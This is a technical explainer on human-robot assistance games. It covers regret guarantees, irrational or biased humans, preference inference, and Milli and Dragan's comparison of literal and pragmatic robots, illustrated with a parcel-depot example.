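The benchmark is the best fixed pair in hindsight, for the goals that actually came up, and α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If that pair would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds and the players earned 500, the regret is about 0.632 × 900 − 500 = 69. The algorithms keep the regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero or below.

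The guarantee is only just useful for the depot's payoffs. Sixty-three percent of 10 is 6.3, slightly more than the pair already earns at (b, y). If sorting by destination were worth 9, the guarantee would be 5.7, and players who stayed at (b, y) forever would meet it. The algorithms may do better than their guarantee, but the proof doesn't show that they will.

The factor of 0.63 comes from the difficulty of choosing a good set of replies. Suppose the human has two buttons, the robot has three carts, and there are six equally common kinds of order. Cart 1 can carry orders 1, 2, 3 and 4, cart 2 can carry 1, 2 and 5, and cart 3 can carry 3, 4 and 6. When the human presses a button, the robot brings the cart assigned to it, and the pair scores 1 if that cart can carry the order. A planner who starts with the cart that can carry the most kinds of order picks cart 1, and adding either of the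 others brings the total to only five. Carts 2 and 3 together would cover all six.

Carts 1 and 2 also form a worse equilibrium, as (b, y) does at the depot. With those carts, the human can't serve a sixth order however she uses the buttons. As long as she presses one button for orders 1 to 4 and the other for the rest, the robot can't gain by changing carts either.

With many buttons and carts, this becomes the well-known problem of choosing a limited number of sets that together cover as much as possible. Feige proved in 1998 that no efficient method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) of the best coverage unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient assistance algorithm with a better guarantee would also exceed Feige's limit for the covering problem. They reach the 0.63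 guarantee by using a property that the two problems share, which is that adding a reply to a larger robot set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set contained in it. Good approximate methods exist for problems with this property.

The players still have to coordinate without a planner who controls both. The human's program computes a policy for each player, but the assistant's program doesn't have the one for the assistant. The assistant's program keeps a separate record for each human action and learns by trial and error which response earns the most reward after that action.

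The pair can reach the best joint policy if the human changes policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. The pair's regret is at most the sum of two main parts: the regret of a planner controlling both players, and the assistant's *tracking regret*, which compares its rewards with those of the best reply policy for each stretch between the human's changes. If the human changes policy p times in T rounds, good learning methods keep the tracking regret to about √(Tp). The human's program limits p to about √T, partly by reusing the same random draws from round to round, so that small changes in its calculations rarely change her policy. The tracking regret is then about √(T × √T), or T^(3/4).

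With a total regret of order T^(3/4), the pair needs 16 times as many rounds to halve the average regret. A shared code lowers the total to order T^(1/2), so the pair needs only four times as many. Before the game starts, the players agree on which sequence of human actions stands for which assistant policy. Whenever the human changes policy, she uses this code to signal the assistant's half of the new joint policy, and the assistant switches to it without experimenting. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on T^(1/2). Whether players can reach that rate without a code is an open question.

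The human's role resembles commitment because she keeps her policy while the assistant adapts to it, even in rounds when another policy would earn more against the assistant's current behavior. The guarantee holds only if she follows the prescribed program and knows the rewards for every goal.

The goals also have to be independent of how the players act. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game where the assistant must name the goal and the human has one signal fewer than there are goals. They show that if an adversary can pick each goal after studying the earlier rounds, it can always find one that the assistant will name correctly at most half the time. With three goals, the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight is right at least two thirds of the time, so the players fall short of it by at least one sixth of a point per round, however long they play. The proof relies on the human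 and assistant choosing their policies separately. The guarantee does not cover milder cases either, such as a person whose wishes change in response to what the robot does.

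## What happens when the human is irrational in arbitrary ways, or never stops being so?

Each guarantee so far requires the human to do no worse than before, to make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, or to run a prescribed program. People sometimes do none of these things, and the guarantees that remain for the human and robot depend on how the human falls short.

| The human | What the pair can still count on |
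|---|---|
| keeps one policy forever | the most that any robot could earn with that policy |
| sometimes changes for the worse | the starting payoff minus the sum of all the errors |
| may do anything, but the robot knows her current policy | the payoff that the robot's safest policy guarantees |
| has a hidden goal and an unknown bias | nothing, until the robot assumes something about the bias |
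| judges risky choices by something other than their average payoff | convergence in some small games, but not in all |

### A human who never changes

If the human at the depot never leaves a, the pair stays at 4 points. The robot is already playing its best response to her, so it can't recover any of the 6 points they lose relative to the best pair of policies. A partner who never changes is effectively part of the robot's surroundings, so finding the best response to her is an ordinary planning problem.

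The same applies to someone who makes a mistake at a steady rate. Suppose she means to sort by destination (c) but does so on only a share p of days, and takes the large parcels (b) on the rest. For the robot, sorting by destination (z) yields 10p on average and taking the small parcels (y) yields 6(1 − p), so it should sort by destination when p is above 3/8 and otherwise take the small parcels. At exactly 3/8, either choice averages only 3.75. A human who plays b every day is a better partner, because the robot can adapt fully to a mistake she always makes.

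A human can have a persistent bias without having a fixed policy. Suppose she responds to the robot but hates letting a parcel go past, so she values b at 4 less than it is worth. With x, she sees 4 for a and 1 for b, and with y, she sees 3 for a and 2 for b, so she plays a in both cases. A pair that starts with her playing a and takes turns responding earns 4 forever. But if the robot commits to z, c looks best to her at 10, so she plays it and the pair earns 10 despite her bias. We can blame the whole shortfall on her only if no robot policy would have changed what she did.

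### A human who sometimes gets worse

The payoff chain breaks as soon as she adopts a worse policy, but it breaks only by as much as she loses. Let δₖ be the most she loses when she changes from Hₖ₋₁ to Hₖ, and let εₖ be the most by which the robot's new policy Rₖ falls short of its best response to Hₖ. Then:

U(Hₖ, Rₖ₋₁) ≥ U(Hₖ₋₁, Rₖ₋₁) − δₖ

U(Hₖ, Rₖ) ≥ U(Hₖ, Rₖ₋₁) − εₖ

The second line holds because Rₖ₋₁ earns no more with Hₖ than the best response does. Putting the two together and adding up K steps gives

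U(H_K, R_K) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) − (δ₁ + ε₁ + δ₂ + ε₂ + … + δ_K + ε_K)

With no errors, this is the chain that follows from Milli and Dragan's definitions.

If the errors shrink quickly, they do limited damage. Suppose the robot responds perfectly and the human's errors are at most 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. They add up to less than 1, so a pair whose payoff starts at 4 stays above 3. The payoff also converges. The payoff plus the sum of all errors so far never falls and has an upper limit, so it converges. The sum of errors converges too, so the payoff must as well.

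The bound can become useless even if the errors shrink toward zero. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum passes 4 at the 31st step, and from then on the bound guarantees nothing for a pair that started at 4. Errors that stay at 0.1 add up to 4 in 40 steps.

At the depot, the human's errors can eventually lead to a higher payoff, which the bound does not suggest. Suppose she starts at (a, x) and moves 2.5 percent of her days from a to c at each step. While the robot plays x, each step lowers the payoff by 0.1, from 4 to 2.9 after eleven steps. At the twelfth, she plays c on 30 percent of days. Now x earns 2.8 and z earns 3, so the robot switches to z. This makes c her best policy, and if she starts improving again she can reach 10. She could not have reached this point under the improving-response condition. If she instead keeps losing 0.1 at every step, she moves back and forth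 between a and c, and the payoff stays around 2.9.

### A human who may do anything

The payoff stops falling there because the robot has something to fall back on. To see this in the simplest case, give the robot a fourth policy, w. It moves to a belt of its own and gets 2 (that is, 200 parcels an hour) out of the door whatever the human does. If it knows her current policy H, then

U(H, BR(H)) ≥ U(H, w) = 2

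This requires no assumptions about how the human behaves. She can act at random or out of spite, and she can change her policy every day, as long as the robot knows the new policy before it chooses its own.

The depot robot can do better than this without w. Each of x, y and z earns 0 with some human policy, but the robot can mix them. If it plays x five days in seven and z the other two, it averages 20/7 (about 2.86) with a, 3.57 with b and 2.86 with c. The best response to a known policy earns at least as much as this mixture, so the human can't push the payoff below 20/7 while the robot knows her policy. She can hold it to exactly 20/7 by playing a five days in seven and c the other two.

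A robot that doesn't know her policy is guaranteed this floor only if it plays the mixture, which can greatly reduce what it earns. It would average 3.57 instead of 6 with a human who takes the large parcels, and 2.86 instead of 10 with one who sorts by destination. If it guesses y instead and she plays c, it earns 0.

Usually the robot knows her policy roughly. Write Ĥ for the policy it assumes, and let d be the share of her days that we would have to reassign to turn Ĥ into H. (Statisticians call d the total variation distance.) If payoffs lie between 0 and M, reassigning those days changes the payoff with any given robot policy by at most Md. So:

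U(H, BR(Ĥ)) ≥ U(Ĥ, BR(Ĥ)) − Md ≥ U(Ĥ, BR(H)) − Md ≥ U(H, BR(H)) − 2Md

The robot therefore loses at most 2Md by responding to the wrong policy. Suppose it predicts that the human plays c on 40 percent of days and b on the rest. It chooses z because it expects z to earn 4 and y to earn 3.6. If the human actually plays c on 30 percent of days, z earns 3 and y would have earned 4.2, so the robot loses 1.2, which is within the bound of 2 for d = 0.1.

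We can use 2Md as the robot's error εₖ in the earlier sum. To keep this error to 0.2 per step at the depot, the robot has to know her policy to within one percent. If she divides her days evenly between two policies, the robot has to count about 1,600 days before its estimate is typically that close, and she must not change in the meantime.

### A human whose bias is unknown

So far the robot could in principle learn her policy by counting her actions. But in an assistance game, it sees her actions and not the goals behind them. Suppose she keeps putting parcels for district 7 in the bin for district 1. She may be misreading the code, or she may know that one van now serves both districts. The robot could measure her bias if it knew her goal, or work out her goal if it knew her bias, but it knows neither.

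Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a person's behaviour alone reveals neither what she wants nor how she pursues it. They describe her as a pair (p, R). The reward function R specifies what she wants. The *planner* p turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all her skill, habits and biases. If the robot knows her policy π in every situation, it looks for pairs with p(R) = π.

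If the human can be irrational in arbitrary ways, every reward function is consistent with her behavior. Suppose her policy is π, and a planner is any function from reward functions to policies. One possible planner ignores its input and always outputs π, so it produces her policy from any reward function R. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because this argument already assumes the robot knows everything she would do. New surroundings helped the robot narrow down a rational partner's goal in the Maze-Maker game, but they may not help when the partner's rationality is in doubt.

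A robot that doesn't know the goal can't guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose a robot must go left or right, and one possible goal gives 1 for left and −1 for right, while the other gives the reverse. The worst possible loss is 2, because going in the wrong direction earns 2 less than going in the other. A robot that flips a fair coin loses 1 on average under both goals, and a robot that favors one direction loses more than 1 on average under one of them.

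The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. Any pair that fits also yields the policy, since one only has to apply p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three useless pairs are hardly more complex than the policy:

- She wants nothing and simply follows π.
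- She wants only to do whatever π prescribes, and does it perfectly.
- She wants to avoid doing what π prescribes, and always picks the worst action by her own standards.

A robot that believed the first would have no reason to help her, and one that believed the second would keep her doing what she already does, mistakes included. More troubling, if (p, R) fits her behavior, so does (−p, −R), which describes a person with the opposite goals who pursues them exactly backwards. The negated pair takes only two more minus signs to write down, so simplicity barely helps the robot tell what she wants from the opposite.

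The argument is complete only if the sensible explanation is noticeably longer than the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and they give reasons. A full account of the human's biases would have to specify their sizes, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, a question on which cultures differ and a person may change her mind.

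These reasons show that the sensible pair is complicated, but the argument needs it to be more complicated than the useless pairs, which contain her whole policy and so are complicated too. If her brain really does produce her behaviour by pursuing goals in a biased way, the sensible pair might be the shortest program for the policy, and the useless pairs, which add a few symbols to it, would be slightly longer. The reasoning may also prove too much, since one could "explain" the universe with a single law that lists every event, yet physicists still trust simplicity to lead them to better laws. The physics objection can be answered, because a physicist who only wants predictions can use any split between laws and starting conditions that gives the right ones, but a robot has to know which part of a person's behaviour to serve and which part to make up for.

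Even if the sensible pair is the shortest, the margin is small. Suppose the robot halves the weight of an explanation for each extra bit of length, and the two minus signs add ten bits. The robot then considers the opposite goal about a thousand times less likely than the true one. But if the explanation "she wants nothing" is ten bits shorter than the true one, the robot favors it by about a thousand to one. Nobody can compute these lengths, so in practice the robot can't use simplicity to identify the true explanation.

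The first result, that every goal fits the human's behaviour, doesn't depend on any of this. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs *normative assumptions* about what people tend to want or what counts as reasonable, and that it can't learn these from observation. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, since people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Asking the human what she wants also requires a normative assumption, because her answer is more behaviour, and the robot has to assume that she means it.

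### Which assumption to make

The usual assumption is that the human is Boltzmann-rational. Her action frequencies alone can't disprove this because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is noisily optimal for some reward function, which need not be her own. Suppose the depot robot plays x, and from habit she plays a on 70 percent of days, b on 20 percent and c on 10 percent. A robot that assumes β = 1 concludes that a is worth ln(70/20), or 1.25, more to her than b, when b is actually worth 1 more than a. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls inferring rewards from behaviour ill-posed because many rewards yield the same behaviour.

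Repeating a mistake misleads the robot further. Suppose the robot assumes that the human picks the right bin e², or about 7.4, times as often as the wrong one. Each time she puts a parcel for district 7 in bin 1, the robot's odds that such parcels belong there rise by a factor of 7.4. After five parcels, they have risen by a factor of about 22,000. This happens because the robot treats each placement as independent evidence, when all five come from the same misreading of the code.

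*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites two proofs that such inferences are fragile. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong model of the human almost always leads to a wrong reward function. The Boltzmann assumption still identifies the right behaviour in the long run if she takes the best action more often than any other, but the sorter with the misread code doesn't do that. Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that when actions lie on a continuous scale, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. This doesn't contradict the bound of 2Md above, which applies when the robot knows roughly what she does under each goal, whereas here it has to infer the goal.

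One can instead assume that the human's mistakes diminish over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees a learner's actions but not her rewards, like a film service whose customer is still finding out that she likes thrillers. In one version, the learner's average loss per round shrinks to zero. The observer then needs only to assume that her most recent action is best. If the learner loses at most f(T) in total over T rounds, the observer's guesses lose at most 1 + f(T).

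But the observer can't learn how much she values the other options. Once a worker has settled on b, her choices don't show whether a is worth 3 or 5.9 to her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of estimating her rewards, there is some learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average error never shrinks.

In the other version, her estimates of the rewards become accurate but she still chooses with Boltzmann noise. Her remaining mistakes are then informative. If the robot at the depot always plays y and she has β = 1, she eventually chooses b on 95 percent of days, a on 4.7 percent and c on 0.2 percent. The logarithm of 95/4.7 is 3, which is how much more b earns than a. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer that matches observed frequencies in this way gets the rewards right on average in the long run, provided it knows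 β and the sum of all the rewards. The observer therefore learns more from a person who always chooses noisily than from one who becomes perfect. Neither version covers the worker who misreads the code forever, because she keeps losing and her losses aren't random.

Schwarzer and colleagues use examples to learn how people err, rather than assuming it. They start with a set of tasks whose rewards they know, and record what people do in each. One neural network condenses the recorded behaviour into a description of the task, and a second uses that description to predict the reward in any state. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions. At the depot, a manager could tell the worker which bin each parcel belongs in and record where she puts it. The program would learn that a parcel in bin 1 may well be for district 7.

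Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this gives the best predictions the behaviour allows, whatever the bias. In tests it came close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark of biased planners, and on simulated robot-arm tasks it inferred rewards about as well as the demonstrations permitted. If the worker puts all parcels for districts 1 and 7 in the same bin, for example, the robot can't tell from her behaviour which is which.

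This method is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the known rewards supply the missing assumption. Somebody has to decide what counts as success in the training tasks. People must also behave the same way later as they did in training. A worker who is careful only while her manager is recording her breaks that condition, and one who starts relying on the robot to catch her mistakes might too.

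### A human who doesn't go by averages

Some people depart from the standard model without making mistakes by their own standards. A cautious worker may care more about her bad days than about her average. Economists sometimes model this with *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes.

If the robot always does the same thing, this makes no difference at the depot, because each of the human's actions then earns the same payoff every day and her best response is the usual one. It matters in fictitious play, where she responds to the robot's whole record. Suppose the robot has played y on 60 percent of days and z on 40 percent. Against that record, b averages 3.6 and c averages 4. But b earns nothing on only 40 percent of days, so its worst half averages 1.2, while c earns nothing on 60 percent of days, so its worst half averages 0. She therefore chooses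 b. If she was playing c before, switching lowers the average payoff by 0.4, and more experience won't make her regret it.

Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang (2026), in *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers*, ask whether play still converges when players judge options by something other than expected utility. They redefine equilibrium as a pair of policies in which each player's choices are best by that player's own measure.

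With two actions each, the answer is mostly yes. In the depot example without a and x, let q be the share of y in the robot's record. A human who compares average payoffs switches from c to b when q passes 5/8, and one who considers only the worst half of her outcomes switches when q passes 1/2. There is still only one switching point, so Liang and colleagues can carry over the existing proof of convergence. A human who considers only her worst fifth values both options at 0 whenever q is between 0.2 and 0.8. Play still converges if she always breaks the tie in the same way, but the outcome it reaches may depend on which option she picks. If both records start out half and half, she ends up earning 10 with the robot if she breaks ties in favor of c, and 6 if she favors b.

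Other measures, such as one that subtracts a penalty for the squared shortfall on below-average days, can make her switch back and forth. Liang and colleagues give an example where a player's preference between two options changes three times as the partner's share of one action rises from 0 to 1. Both players' averages still converge in every two-by-two game where each player has finitely many such switching points and the preference actually reverses at each one.

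The proof represents the two players' averages as a point in a square and divides the square into cells along the switching points. Within a cell, neither player's choice changes, so the point moves in a straight line toward a corner. The point could keep moving forever only by crossing some line repeatedly. But the motion shrinks every region of the square at a constant rate, and a closed loop would have to enclose a region that keeps its size. The crossings therefore converge to one point, which is an equilibrium.

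With one more action, the proof fails and play can fail to converge. Liang and colleagues construct a game where one player has two actions and judges them by the worst fifth of outcomes, while the other has three and judges them by their average outcome. In the continuous-time version, the players' running averages can follow a closed loop of eight straight segments. While the second player repeats one action, the first changes preference three times, whereas a player who went by averages would change at most once. These changes eventually make the second player switch actions, and the loop continues. The players' total experience quadruples with each circuit, so they switch less and less often but never settle.

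Liang and colleagues state this result for two-player games in general and don't claim that the players share a payoff. It also matters which player is cautious. If the player with two actions maximizes its average payoff, the other can use CVaR with any number of actions, and play converges if that other player has finitely many switching points and no awkward ties. So play can converge between a cautious human with many routines and a robot that has only two and maximizes its average payoff. None of these theorems covers the full depot game, in which each player has three policies.

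### Faulty and hostile teammates

A teammate who breaks down at random is no harder to deal with than a human with a fixed error rate. A hostile teammate no longer shares the robot's payoff, so the robot does worse as she plays better. If she sees that the robot plays y, she plays c and the robot earns 0. The mixture of x and z still guarantees 2.86 on average, even if she knows about it, as long as she can't predict each day's choice.

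The robot should guard against hostility only if hostility is fairly likely. Suppose its partner is normally a worker who plays b, but with probability h is an enemy who does whatever hurts most. Then playing y gives an average payoff of 6(1 − h), while the mixture averages 3.57 with the worker and 2.86 with the enemy. The mixture is better only if h is above 46 percent.

It would be better to find out which partners to trust. *Iterated Reasoning with Mutual Information in Cooperative and Byzantine Decentralized Teaming* (Konan, Seraj and Gombolay, 2022) trains teams of agents to do this. Each agent guesses an action from what it sees, then, k times over, exchanges guesses with its neighbours and revises its own. This is level-k reasoning in which agents exchange real messages instead of imagining their partners. The paper shows that when all rewards are positive, training makes the agents'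 actions increasingly dependent on each other, which helps an honest team but also lets a lying agent influence all its neighbours.

Konan and colleagues therefore made a second version that learns from whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. When following a neighbour leads to a worse result than expected, training can weaken the link between the two agents' actions. They applied this version to a form of the *Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which generals exchange messages and the loyal ones have to agree on a plan despite traitors among them. Because the agents learn whom to discount from the harm done during training, they can't learn to discount a traitor who behaves well until training is over.

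## Is it safer for the robot to assume a literal or a pedagogic human?

Suppose a robot sees a person stay on the pavement. She may just be walking that way, or she may be showing the robot that the grass is forbidden. The literal robot R₀ assumes she is the literal human H₀, and the pragmatic robot R₁ assumes she is the pedagogic human H₁. Either assumption may be wrong, and Milli and Dragan asked which is safer.

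### The ranking and its proof

They prove that in every common-payoff game:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first two inequalities repeat the payoff chain, since R₁ is a best response to H₁ and H₁ is an improving response to R₀. The third is new and holds because R₀ is a best response to H₀, so R₁ can't earn more with H₀ than R₀ does.

At the depot, if the literal human takes any parcel (a), the four pairs earn:

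| | Literal robot (x) | Pragmatic robot (y) |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal human (a)** | 4 | 3 |
| **Pedagogic human (b)** | 5 | 6 |

The four human-robot pairs earn 6, 5, 4, and 3. Of the two mismatched pairs, the literal robot with the pedagogic human earns 5, and the pragmatic robot with the literal human earns 3. From this difference, Milli and Dragan conclude that misspecification is worse when the robot is pragmatic and the human is literal. They write that this pair "always" does worse than the other mismatched pair, although the proof also allows ties.

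The two mismatched pairs have different humans as well as different robots. They differ by 2 points, but 1 of those points comes from the human playing b instead of a, and would remain if both humans worked with the literal robot. A designer chooses only the robot, so the useful comparison is between two robots working with the same human.

### Which mistake costs more?

The literal robot has the better worst case. It earns at least 4 with these two humans, while the pragmatic robot may earn only 3. However, the pragmatic robot has the better best case. Both results hold in every common-payoff game, because the first and last pairs in the ranking always include the pragmatic robot.

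The ranking doesn't show which wrong assumption about the human loses more reward. At the depot, each loses 1. A literal robot earns 5 with the pedagogic human when it could have earned 6, and a pragmatic robot earns 3 with the literal human when it could have earned 4. If the reward for (b, y) were 9 instead of 6, every step of the proof would still hold, but the literal robot would lose 4 and the pragmatic robot would still lose 1.

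The better choice then depends on how common each kind of human is. If a share p of people are literal, the literal robot averages 4p + 5(1 − p) and the pragmatic robot averages 3p + 6(1 − p). The literal robot does better only when p is above one half. With the payoff of 9, p must be above four fifths. In general, if the literal robot's mistake lowers its payoff by L and the pragmatic robot's mistake lowers its payoff by P, the literal robot does better when p is above L/(L + P).

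The literal robot doesn't always do better on this measure in simulations. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen simulation with noisy humans, the literal robot lost 22 percentage points when it misjudged the human, while the pragmatic robot lost 7. The literal robot would therefore have been better only if more than about three quarters of the people were literal.

The ranking also covers only these two humans. If the human reasons one step further than H₁, the literal robot's worst case can get worse. In the game with four actions per player that badly slowed fictitious play, with h4 as the starting point, the literal robot plays r1 and earns 1 with the literal human. The pedagogic human plays h1, the pragmatic robot replies with r4, and a human who best responds to that robot plays h3. With this third human, the literal robot earns 0 and the pragmatic robot earns 4.

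### The robot has to best respond

The proof uses the robot's best response twice, so the ranking can fail if the robot has the right beliefs but doesn't act on them in the best way. In the grass example, a literal robot that sees the human take the pavement gives "forbidden" a probability of 2/3, while a pragmatic robot gives it 4/5. The ranking depends on how the pair's payoff is computed from these beliefs:

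| Pair | Chance that the robot guesses the rule | Average log probability of the true rule | Average probability of the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 0.88 | −0.31 | 0.80 |
| pedagogic human, literal robot | 0.88 | −0.34 | 0.75 |
| literal human, literal robot | 0.75 | −0.48 | 0.67 |
| literal human, pragmatic robot | 0.75 | −0.51 | 0.70 |

In the first column, the robot names the more likely rule. Both robots then make the same guesses, so the ranking holds with two ties. In the second column, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the robot gives to the true rule. If "forbidden" is true with probability q and the robot reports probability r, its expected score is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r), which is highest at r = q. The robot's best response is therefore to report its actual belief, and the ranking holds without ties.

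The last inequality fails in the third column, where the score is the probability itself. A robot scored this way does best by putting all its belief on the more likely rule, so after seeing the pavement it should report 1. With a literal human, the pragmatic robot's 4/5 is too confident, but it scores higher than the literal robot's 2/3 because it is closer to 1. If the literal robot reported 1, the pair would score 0.75 and the inequality would hold again.

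If a robot does slightly worse than the best partner for its human, the corresponding inequality weakens only slightly. Suppose R₀ earns at most ε less with the literal human than her best partner would. Then U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁) − ε. The first inequality weakens in the same way if R₁ falls short with the pedagogic human. R₁ can fall short even if it calculates perfectly, because the human may not behave as its model predicts.

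### Sixty people on a colored grid

To see what happens with real people, Milli and Dragan used recordings from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Ho and colleagues recruited sixty people online and excluded two because of missing data. Each person moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. Every point was worth two cents.

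After practising, all participants learned which colors were safe. One group played only for points. The other group also played for points, but knew that another person would watch their moves and then use what they revealed on a different grid. Participants in this group would receive the observer's points as a bonus. The first group corresponds to the literal human and the second to the pedagogic human.

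The people who were teaching visited a wider variety of colored tiles than the other group, stayed on safe colored tiles when they could have used white ones, and returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times. The two groups didn't differ in the points they won themselves, so teaching reduced these people's scores little or not at all.

Milli and Dragan then gave the recordings to two simulated robots. Both robots started by giving each reward function a probability of 1/8. They updated these probabilities with each move and, at the end, chose the most likely reward function. A random guess would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

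The literal robot assumed that people choose moves by the Boltzmann formula, based on the points they can still earn. The pragmatic robot assumed that they use the same formula with an extra reward for teaching:

r′ = r + κ × (increase in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function)

Here κ measures how much the person cares about teaching. Without discounting, the extra rewards add up to κ times the literal robot's final belief in the truth, minus κ times its initial belief of 1/8. A detour over a safe purple tile is therefore worthwhile if it increases the literal robot's belief in the truth enough.

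The model and its settings came from Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, who had found that these settings best reproduced the qualitative pattern of people's behavior. Milli and Dragan chart the accuracy of each pair without printing the figures, but they give the order:

| Pair | Rank predicted by the theorem | Rank with real people |
|---|---|---|
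| teaching people, pragmatic robot | 1 | 2 |
| teaching people, literal robot | 2 | 1 |
| literal people, literal robot | 3 | 3 |
| literal people, pragmatic robot | 4 | 4 |

The literal robot did significantly better with people who were teaching than the pragmatic robot did with literal people, as the theorem predicts. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did better than the pragmatic robot when people were trying to teach. That difference was not significant, so the data show that the pragmatic robot lacked its expected advantage, but not that it was worse.

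Milli and Dragan take the ranking as a reason for the robot to assume a literal human, whichever kind it meets. Their evidence for this is narrower than the theorem because it comes from 58 people, one type of grid and one model of teaching. The participants also thought they were teaching a person, and people might teach a robot differently.

### Why did the pragmatic robot lose its advantage?

When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated humans who followed the two models exactly, the pragmatic robot did best with the pedagogic human, as expected. The problem therefore had to be that real teachers differed from the modeled one.

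They hypothesized that people asked to teach sometimes act literally. The ranking suggests that this would hurt the pragmatic robot more, because its payoff is the highest of the four with a pedagogic human and the lowest with a literal one, while the literal robot's payoffs lie in between. If the human at the depot plays b, as a teacher would, on a share α of days and a on the rest, the literal robot's average payoff is 4 + α and the pragmatic robot's is 3 + 3α. Each day she plays a instead of b therefore lowers the pragmatic robot's payoff by 3 and the literal robot's by 1.

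A pragmatic robot is more sensitive because it treats the actions she doesn't take as evidence. Suppose the robot watching the walk initially gives "grass is allowed" a probability of 3/4, and expects a teacher to use the grass three times in four when it is allowed. After she takes the pavement, the literal robot's belief that grass is allowed falls to 60 percent, so it still guesses "allowed". The pragmatic robot's belief falls to 43 percent, so it guesses "forbidden". With a literal human, who often takes the pavement for no particular reason, the pragmatic robot is right 62.5 percent of the time and the literal robot 75 percent. With a teacher, the pragmatic robot is right 81 percent of the time and the literal robot 75 percent. If 70 percent of people teach, the pragmatic robot's advantage shrinks to less than one percentage point.

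The recordings partly supported the hypothesis. Milli and Dragan checked which model fitted each person better. The literal model fitted 89.7 percent of the people who were simply playing better, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 percent of those who were teaching. In simulations where humans followed the pedagogic model 70 percent of the time and the literal model otherwise, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

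Another model has each person switch between literal and pedagogic behavior from move to move, acting pedagogically with probability α. The single value of α that best fit all the teaching participants was 0.5, but even values of 0.01 and 0.99 fit far better than either pure model. This is probably because people occasionally make moves to which a pure model assigns almost no probability. If a pure model gives a move a probability of one in a million, that move alone makes the person's whole record extremely improbable under the model. Mixing in one percent of a model that gives the same move a probability of one half raises its probability to about one in 200.

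If everyone had α = 0.5, the pragmatic robot would still be right 97 percent of the time. When Milli and Dragan gave each simulated person the α that best fitted a real participant, its accuracy fell to 90 percent. These individual values tended to cluster around two levels, so some people taught much more consistently than others. A person who teaches half the time still gives the robot some deliberate signals in most demonstrations, whereas one who never teaches may mislead it throughout.

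But a robot that is right 90 percent of the time would still have beaten the literal robot, so Milli and Dragan acknowledge that their hypothesis explains only part of the result. They attribute the rest to unidentified ways in which people depart from the model, and they regard robustness to these departures as the stronger argument for a literal robot.

An earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues offers a possible example of such a departure. People moved across a grid to one of three goals. For the goal in the lower right corner, the 2016 pedagogic model predicted that teaching would not change their path. Yet people who were teaching took routes with several changes of direction more often, on an average of 0.83 trials compared with 0.26 for those who were not. Ho and colleagues suggest that the teachers were trying to show they were heading directly for that corner. A robot that expected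 only the signals predicted by the model could misread these routes.

### A better prediction can give a worse guess

The pragmatic robot's guesses were no more accurate when Milli and Dragan gave it the mixture model, even though that model fitted the teaching participants far better than the pure pedagogic one.

They prove that a better predictor can even be worse at inferring what a person wants. *Predictive likelihood* is the probability that a model gives to the observed behavior when the goals are known. *Inferential likelihood* is the probability that it gives to the true goals when only the behavior is known. Their example has two goals and three kinds of behavior, which can be pictured as parcels on shelves:

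| | Front shelf | Middle shelf | Back shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent parcels in the record | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary parcels in the record | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1, urgent | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, ordinary | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, urgent | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, ordinary | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly and makes the record four times as probable as model 2 does. Suppose the robot sees only the shelves and has to work out which parcels are urgent. Under both models, the urgency of parcels on the front and back shelves is certain, so only the three parcels on the middle shelf matter.

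If the robot initially considers both kinds equally likely, model 1 gives each of these parcels an even chance of being urgent. It therefore gives the three correct answers a combined probability of 1/8. Model 2 gives "urgent" 1/3 and "ordinary" 2/3, so its combined probability is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/27, which is higher. (The paper prints 8/81, which would reverse the conclusion, but the data it lists give 4/27.)

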